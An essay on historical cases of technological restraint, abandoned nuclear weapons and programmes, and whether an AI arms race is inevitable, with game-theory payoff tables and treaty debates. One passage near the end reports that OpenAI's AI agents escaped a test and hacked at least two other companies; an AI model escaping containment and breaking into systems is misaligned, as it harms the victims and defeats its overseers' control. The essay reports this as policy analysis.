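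## Which nuclear weapons and programmes were given up?

Governments developed the hydrogen bomb and MIRV despite serious objections, but they abandoned several other nuclear weapons, some after years of work. Most states that considered building a nuclear bomb never built one.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, began collecting cases of technological restraint to learn whether anyone could hold back advanced AI. In these cases, people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that seemed attainable and useful. He writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. In online comments to other researchers, he said his preliminary list had about 160 candidate cases. He had also given each case what he called subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how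 well its lessons would transfer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people.

The causes he found vary widely. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting slowed the early Soviet ICBM force, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Some entries may be wrong. For example, Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but some historians have found that villages kept large numbers of guns throughout the period.

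### Five weapons

The nuclear weapons on Maas's list reached very different stages before governments dropped them. The costs below are in the money of the time.

| Weapon | Period of work | How far it got | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | Jet engines ran on reactor heat, on the ground | About $1 billion |
| Project Pluto, a nuclear ramjet missile | 1957–1964 | A full-power engine test on the ground | About $260 million |
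| American radiological weapons | 1940s to about 1954 | 65 field tests in Utah | No clear total |
| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | From 1954 | Design work | Small |
| Safeguard missile defence | 1969–1976 | One working site | About $6 billion |

A nuclear-powered bomber could have stayed in the air for days, because a reactor uses very little fuel. But its crew would have needed heavy shielding, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. In the 1950s the US Air Force flew a converted bomber 47 times with a small reactor aboard to test the shielding, though ordinary engines powered the aircraft. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and President Eisenhower said publicly that he had no evidence for it. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961,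 telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then missiles and aerial refuelling could do most of what the aircraft was meant to do.

Project Pluto came closer to a working weapon. The missile's speed would have forced air into its ramjet engine, where a nuclear reactor would have heated the air and driven it out of the back, propelling the missile at low altitude and about three times the speed of sound. In May 1964 the engine ran at full power for about five minutes in Nevada. The Pentagon cancelled the project six weeks later. ICBMs could reach the same targets much sooner, nobody had found a safe place to fly an unshielded reactor, and the missile might have passed over American allies on its way to the Soviet Union. Some officials also worried that the Soviet Union would respond by building one.

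Russia has now revived the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) reports that Russia launched one, the Burevestnik, from an Arctic island on 21 October 2025. One analyst called it "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one. Russia's chief of staff said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, which is slower than sound, so it is not a copy of the supersonic Pluto. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (The Insider, 2026) reports that both aircraft Russia uses to track missile tests arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, which may have meant that another test was coming. Pluto still shows that a government can refuse a weapon whose engine works, but it is no longer a clear case of a weapon that nobody built.

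Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to make an area dangerous to enter. The US Army tested them between 1949 and 1952 but abandoned them. The material had to come from reactors that could otherwise have made plutonium, it decayed in storage, and it endangered the people who loaded it. Soldiers also already had chemical and nuclear weapons that worked faster. Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned the idea too. All three countries' armed forces lost interest without any legal ban. In 1979 Washington and Moscow jointly proposed a treaty to ban the weapons, but negotiators in Geneva never completed it.

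Teller's 10-gigaton bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When his laboratory proposed it in 1954, Isidor Rabi, by then chairman of the General Advisory Committee, dismissed it as an advertising stunt. It would also have used its energy inefficiently. By the two-thirds rule for blast damage, a thousand 10-megaton bombs, with the same total yield, would devastate ten times the area.

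Missile defence is the only one of the five that the rivals agreed to limit. The ABM Treaty of 1972 and its 1974 protocol allowed the United States only one site, with 100 interceptors. Its site in North Dakota became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. A hundred interceptors could do little against the Soviet missile force, so the site was hardly worth running. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

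The treaty also banned missile defences in space. Maas cites treaty commitments and concern about risk as reasons the United States did not go ahead with Excalibur, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, or Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors in orbit. He may be giving the treaty too much credit. Some of Excalibur's promising test results came from faulty measurements, and the Clinton administration dropped Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The joint restraint lasted thirty years, a long time for a weapon that both armed forces had wanted, until the United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield that would include interceptors in space.

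### States that stopped

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so about three in four of these efforts (22 to 29) left no lasting arsenal. That proportion looks high partly because the count includes governments that only thought about a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, applies a stricter standard in the magazine Asterisk, counting a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards.

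Canada worked on the wartime bomb project and had a reactor running by September 1945, but it chose not to build a bomb. That arguably made it an exception to a claim Robichaud quotes from Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that every country able to build the bomb had so far given in and built one. Sweden and South Africa later gave up the bomb at different stages and for very different reasons.

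Sweden was neutral, rich and close to the Soviet Union. Its military began nuclear research in 1945, and in the 1950s its commanders wanted about a hundred small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. Around 1960 the party settled on a compromise that postponed the decision but allowed research into protection against nuclear weapons, which in practice covered much of bomb design. During the delay, commanders realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Cheap American reactor fuel, sold on condition that it not be put to military use, also weakened the case for Swedish reactors that could have made plutonium. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without having built a bomb.

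South Africa had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s. Its white-minority government feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and had no ally it could count on. But Cuban troops began to leave Angola, the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. He may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a future black-majority government, though he denied it. He ordered the programme closed, and South Africa had dismantled the weapons by 1991. It is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but these were Soviet ones left on their territory.

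Robichaud gives a large role to security guarantees. The United States promised to protect allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. Guarantees probably mattered in West Germany, Japan and South Korea. But Britain and France built bombs even though they belonged to NATO. Sweden ended its programme without a formal guarantee, although some Swedish officials expected American help in a war.

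Outside pressure has also had mixed results. South Africa built its bombs while under a United Nations arms embargo, though the hope of ending its isolation later gave it a reason to disarm. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to expand his secret weapons programme and pursue it with more determination. Cost mattered in Sweden, where the army and air force had other uses for the money, but it did not stop Pakistan, whose prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to.

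In both Sweden and South Africa, the decision seems to have depended most on whether leaders thought they needed the bomb and on who was in power at home. Security guarantees and pressure can change whether leaders think they need it. Robichaud thinks another influence, the growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, may matter even more. This is hard to test because the norm grew while states were also gaining allies, signing treaties and facing tighter export controls. Sweden made its compromise before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

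### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

South Africa still had its weapons engineers in 1991, so it could presumably have rebuilt its bombs fairly quickly. Rebuilding them after fifty years might be much harder. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. Designing and making them depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but if the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

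Their evidence begins with how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated the job. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up that autumn, called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

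In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Spinardi, MacKenzie describes the problems the plan had missed. The laboratory meant to use a gun to shoot one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 it found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction early and ruin the explosion. It had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Staff then had to learn to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and to set it off at every point at almost the same time.

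The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then a design program could run to a million lines of code, but one interviewee said such programs explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. They handled what the programs could not explain with judgement learned from test explosions. The interviewees had a reason to stress how hard they were to replace, because governments were discussing a permanent test ban. The United States has not tested since 1992, and its laboratories still certify the old warheads every year. This suggests they can maintain known designs without tests, though it does not show that newcomers could produce good new ones.

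MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison with the Soviet Union is weaker. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description, Soviet scientists took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But they also had to make the plutonium. Their first production reactor started up in June 1948, about fourteen months before their first bomb test, so a shortage of plutonium may have delayed them more than a lack of skill in bomb design.

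A later American case fits the argument better. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish one of its submarine warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make it, and that nearly everyone who knew had retired or left. Restarting production took years. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not recognised. So even a laboratory system that had never closed could lose a skill within about twenty years, though it later regained it.

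The main objection is that rebuilding would be faster than inventing. The Livermore laboratory tested part of this in the 1960s with its Nth Country Experiment. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce "a credible weapon design" from unclassified sources. They chose the harder implosion method, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought would work. However, they did not have to build the bomb, which requires much of the tacit knowledge.

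MacKenzie and Spinardi accept part of the objection. People who rebuild a bomb would know that it can work and roughly how hard it is. They could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. They might take short cuts to a crude device, as South Africa did to some extent. The gun design that Los Alamos had to abandon for plutonium works with enriched uranium. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one, and South Africa also used the gun design.

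Skill is also only one of the things a country needs to build nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis also lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what people think the weapons mean. This process is roughly the reverse of what Thomas Hughes called technological momentum.

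If all of these had decayed, a capable state might need several years to rebuild. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test. A delay that long could give other governments time to notice and respond, though it would not make disarmament permanent. The need to rebuild also means that a nuclear capability lasts only while people maintain it, which does not fit well with the idea that technology moves forward by itself.

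### Did governments drop only useless weapons?

A determinist could accept all these cases and reply that governments gave up only what was useless or redundant. Gietelink Oldenziel, responding to Maas's examples, asked for more discussion of whether contingent historical causes had really stopped each technology. He especially doubted the idea, which Maas repeats, that early electric cars declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The limits of early batteries look like a better explanation, since batteries improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

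Maas argues that when a state turns down a weapon because of risk, cost or morality, later observers tend to infer from the outcome that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if the weapon had been workable. *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who makes a similar complaint about the history of technology in general. He writes that people see only the results and wrongly assume that there was no other path to the present.

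This is a fair warning, but it does not show that any particular weapon was worth having. Determinists also have to explain why governments often keep redundant weapons, such as the surplus missile types that Herbert York complained about after Sputnik. If redundancy were enough to end a programme, several of those missiles should have been cancelled as Pluto was. Pluto was also redundant only because the United States had already paid for ICBMs.

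A fairer test is to check, in documents from before the decision, whether officials expected the weapon to work and thought it would do something useful that their other weapons could not. If they believed both and still refused it, they showed restraint, even if the weapon later looked like a bad idea. If they already thought it was useless, their refusal is weak evidence about whether people can resist a tempting technology.

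Most of the five weapons do poorly on this test. Kennedy doubted that the nuclear aircraft would ever be useful, and Teller's enormous bomb had no clear military purpose. Officials had good reason to think Pluto's engine would work, because it had just done so, but they thought ICBMs would do the job better. Radiological weapons fail for much the same reason. Missile defence does better, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large system and thought it would save American lives, although Robert McNamara and many scientists thought Soviet missiles would overwhelm it.

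Sweden is the clearest case. When its politicians put off the decision around 1960, its commanders still wanted the bomb and its scientists expected to be able to build one. The commanders lost interest only later, so anyone who looks only at the mid-1960s would wrongly conclude that Sweden had dropped a weapon nobody wanted. South Africa had built bombs, which stopped seeming useful because politics changed in the region and at home. Neither country was a superpower facing an equal rival, so these cases are stronger evidence against determinism about who gets the bomb than against determinism about the race between Washington and Moscow.

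The test has a weakness, since officials may call a weapon useless because they have already decided to cancel it. Private papers and the views of people who lost the argument can help expose this.

Another question is which cases to include. In *No True Scotland*, a 2026 essay on his blog criticalmaas, Maas discusses a related problem with premodern societies, which people often dismiss as evidence because they were not "true" technological civilisations. He considers five standards for a true one: familiar trappings such as monuments and roads, lasting art, human welfare, the ability to survive, and a contribution to the industrial revolution. He finds that none gives a defensible cutoff, and proposes including all these societies and weighing each case on its own terms. Earlier in the series, he had answered people who said that unusual technological paths were frivolous, were obvious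 dead ends, or simply reflected local materials and needs.

By the same rule, nobody should exclude Sweden because it was small, or radiological weapons because they now look impractical. Maas borrows an example of lost evidence from the historian Benjamin Breen. The Kushan empire built enormous wooden towers near modern Peshawar in the second century, but they burned down, and we know the past only through what survived. Unbuilt weapons also leave few traces, so there may have been more of them than anyone has counted.

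Maas went looking for restraint, so his 160 cases are not a fair sample. They can show that restraint happens and what can cause it, but not how often it happens. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the weapons that went ahead despite similar doubts. A historian could, for example, list every nuclear weapon that the American armed services and laboratories formally proposed between 1945 and 1965, record what officials thought of each one at the time, and only then look up which ones the country built.

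## Why do people call an AI arms race inevitable, and who disagrees?

Governments that gave up nuclear weapons mostly had another weapon that did the same job, or faced no equal rival. People who call an AI arms race inevitable think that neither will be true of AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will give a decisive advantage to the state that leads in it.
2. Rival states will therefore pursue it.
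3. No state can verify that its rivals are holding back.
4. So each state must race, even if all of them would be safer if none did.

This is closer to Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism, in which societies that refuse a useful technology lose out to those that adopt it, than to technological determinism. The pressure comes from rivalry, and the technology is only what the rivals compete for.

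Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the first premise most plainly when he wrote in June 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That October, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote both men as examples of the case for racing.

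In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Recommending a race is different from claiming that nobody can avoid one, and Congress was free to reject the recommendation.

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison comes closer to the second premise. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he expects AI to be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a struggle between a rising power and an established one, like the one Thucydides described in ancient Greece.

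Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, defend the third premise. They point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see.

### How certain is the advantage?

Katzke and Futerman think AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it improved very suddenly and could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. In their view, rivals could keep up with gradual improvement.

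In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe one way AI might undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, navies would have made a century's worth of progress in finding submarines, so missile submarines might no longer survive a first strike.

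They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They also interviewed senior people in national security, and none was confident that they could predict what AI would do. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, thought the military effect would depend mostly on how well the armed forces absorbed the technology. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent.

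The first premise may be true, but it is a guess about machines nobody has built, whereas after August 1945 everyone could see what an atomic bomb did. Leaders' belief in it could still drive a race, as belief in the missile gap helped drive American missile-building. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that if America doesn't win in AI "then it's game over" (Ferguson, 2026).

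### What researchers take from nuclear history

Aschenbrenner and the commission both compared AI to nuclear weapons, as do many researchers who want to avoid a race. To find out how people use the comparison, Hatz reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI.

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined nuclear terms with AI, then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing agreements cover particular uses of AI. The remaining works dealt with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements,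 and safety regulation within a country.

The analogy has three main uses in these works. Some writers borrowed concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the security dilemma with models of patent races and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. Others looked for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord noted how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project and concluded that no AI project should put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be too close behind. Still others used old proposals to widen the range of proposals for AI. Serious people discussed handing atomic energy to an international agency in 1946, which makes a similar idea for AI seem less eccentric.

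Hatz's main finding is that these uses can be worthwhile even though AI and nuclear weapons differ a great deal. This seems right, but the rules for choosing works made this finding more likely, because they excluded any author who dismissed the analogy and recommended nothing. The review also describes what people have argued without testing whether their lessons are correct.

None of the three uses gives much support to inevitability. Warnings from history are only useful to people who have a choice. Hatz also reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, though they think military uses of AI could produce one.

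### A game with two answers

The inevitability argument is easiest to examine as a game in which two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, so both states race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

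Now suppose that winning alone is worth only 2.5, because the winner might cause a war or lose control of its AI. A state that is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is worth more when p exceeds two-thirds. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, both states might still race, but they might also both hold back, and then neither would have a reason to change its mind.

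Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. An American project could then end China's ability to defend itself, so China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat America's if the Americans lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

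Secrecy would not solve the problem. If China could steal the research, it would keep up, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

Not all of these dangers make winning less valuable to the people who make the decision. A leader who expects to hold concentrated power may welcome it, even though it is terrible for citizens. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government would start a preventive war, and risk a nuclear one, over a rival's apparently harmless data centres while superintelligence is still only a theory. They think preventive war would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

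### How much trust would restraint need?

The answer depends heavily on the payoffs. The table below gives five versions of the game.

| Assumption | Win alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing adds no danger | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Never pays |
| Winning may bring war or loss of control | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
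| Any race has a 50% chance of a disaster worth 0 to both states | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| The same, but defeat is as bad as disaster | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman's illustration | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks states would race even if they knew the danger. In what the commentator calls a "suicide region", Washington and Beijing both understand that AGI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Both would have to race because they would share the risk of extinction but only one could win.

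The two versions with a 50 per cent chance of disaster take that figure from the commentator, who mentions a product with the same chance of exploding. A state does not have to race in either version. Leaders who think defeat is as bad as extinction need more trust, but they would still hold back if they thought the rival was more likely than not to do the same. The commentator is right at lower levels of danger. If disaster is worth 0 and the other payoffs start at their original values, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when the chance of disaster is below 25 per cent. So whether the race is a trap depends largely on how dangerous leaders think it is.

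That is worrying because leaders may accept large risks. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

An example from Katzke and Futerman supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too, far above the 11 per cent in their other illustration. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" therefore holds only if racing is very dangerous compared with being left behind.

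Inspections can help even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, and inspectors would catch a state that cheats with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats gets 2 if caught and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 2d on average. If d is greater than one-half, this is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. But inspectors who take two months to discover the cheating would be too late if a lead of a few weeks is enough to win.

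### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed another way to change the payoffs. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each state could attack the AI infrastructure of any rival that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence. No state would expect its attempt to succeed, so trying to win alone would no longer look attractive. They adapted the idea from mutual assured destruction and combined it with efforts to make America more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

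This proposal accepts much of the first two premises but rejects the conclusion. It does not require states to trust each other, but each would need to know when its rival was getting close to superintelligence and be able to stop it. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not be enough, and that the leading data centres belong to two nuclear-armed countries. An attacker can be fairly sure of retaliation from missile submarines, but nobody knows whether a hacker could stop such a project.

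### Is the other side racing?

Belfield studied the German bomb and the missile gap because he was worried about AI. He feared that well-meaning AI researchers would come to believe in an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme to close it, as the physicists of 1939 and the missile analysts of 1957 had done. He estimated in 2022 that such a programme would cost about $84 billion a year if it took the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project at its peak, about 0.4 per cent. If the rival turned out not to be racing, the programme would mainly bring dangerous AI forward before anyone had made it safe.

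He concluded that researchers should make sure a race exists before they join it, for example by checking whether the rival's best scientists have stopped publishing and where its computing power is. They should also be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, since secrecy protected both earlier mistakes, and remember that a crash programme cannot succeed without them.

This is good advice, but it would be harder to follow now than in 1961. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile launcher, but the photograph will not show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Belfield's warning also applies mainly to governments, because AI companies can see each other's products and know that they are competing.

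Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Cambridge researcher, thinks people are already making this mistake. In *The most dangerous fiction*, he writes that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as the US Air Force and its contractors did with Soviet missiles.

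Rendall and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion about China. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they do not think China is obviously speaking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

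Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. In 1942 newspaper readers had no idea that the United States was building an atomic bomb. But a modern project would probably need enormous data centres, so it would be harder to hide than Los Alamos. The evidence makes it doubtful that China is racing to superintelligence, so the second premise is not an established fact.

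If American leaders act as though China is racing, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to race, even if they are not racing now. Rendall and colleagues think the United States would then risk losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of its AI. Any other competitor could also lose control of its AI, and it would then not matter much who had been ahead.

They suggest starting with cooperation that needs little trust. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more useful to an army, whereas permissive action links do not make warheads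 more powerful. Stafford and colleagues found that safety work can speed up deployment, which is a reason to be careful about sharing it.

### Two views of a deal with China

Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would be worse than useless. They expect American courts to make American companies obey any treaty, while the Chinese government helps Chinese companies ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. Their July 2026 essay came from the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank whose researchers had attacked the action-reaction theory five years earlier.

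They recommend that the United States develop advanced AI as quickly as possible while denying China what it needs to do the same, including chips, the tools that make them, and access to American computers over the internet. They think the two governments want incompatible things from the world and that AI is a means of getting them. They do not claim that the technology leaves no alternative.

Their proposal has a verification problem of its own. They admit that restricted chips already reach China through smuggling and cloud services. Denying chips to China will work for long only if officials can keep track of them, and that ability would provide part of what a treaty requires. The United States and its allies can control exports without China's permission, but a treaty would also require inspecting Chinese data centres, which they could not do without it.

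Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because civilians and soldiers use much the same systems. They think a treaty against superintelligence projects would be easier to verify, since such a project would need the largest data centres. But they concede this could change if developers learned to train superintelligence with far less computing power, or to spread the training over many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The third premise may therefore be too pessimistic now but become true later.

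Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants an agreement soon for another reason. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American cyberattack while they have nothing comparable. They might strengthen their position first by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

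He therefore proposes détente, the relaxation of tension that the superpowers attempted in the 1970s. The United States and China would agree on AI arms control and use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes that Soviet leaders were not ready to limit their arms until they had caught up, but that China needs talks now because it is behind.

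The history only weakly supports that last step. The Soviet Union was much further behind in 1946, yet it rejected the American plan for international control and built its own bomb. A country that fears its rival's lead may prefer to catch up in private. Ferguson's deal might also come too late, because Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, or by October 2027 at the latest.

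Dodge and Hochberg agree with Ferguson that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. They conclude that America should refuse, since a treaty would slow America while China cheated. Ferguson thinks a country that is behind and frightened is dangerous to the leader too. If China would cheat on a treaty and its fear would make it dangerous without one, America would not be safe whether it signed or refused.

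### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

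The frontier lab employees who signed an open letter accepted part of the inevitability argument. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, but they treated this as a problem that better tools could solve. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

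A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop while its rivals carry on, at least briefly and after an alarming incident, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year.

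In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. An agreement among a few American companies would be simpler than a treaty with China, but it would leave out everyone else.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and by the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He wants legislation, and his proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026). Developers would also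 wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, still wants America to stay ahead, and in May 2026 it urged US policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Seeking a lead is compatible with accepting delays if the lead leaves time for them. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, saying that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

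If the United States waited 60 to 90 days with each new model and China never waited, a 12-month American lead would last for four to six models. A six-month lead, Ferguson's minimum for the period after Mythos, would last for two or three. Theft would shorten the lead further, which was Ord's point about the Manhattan Project. Once the lead was gone, the United States would have to stop waiting or persuade China to wait too.

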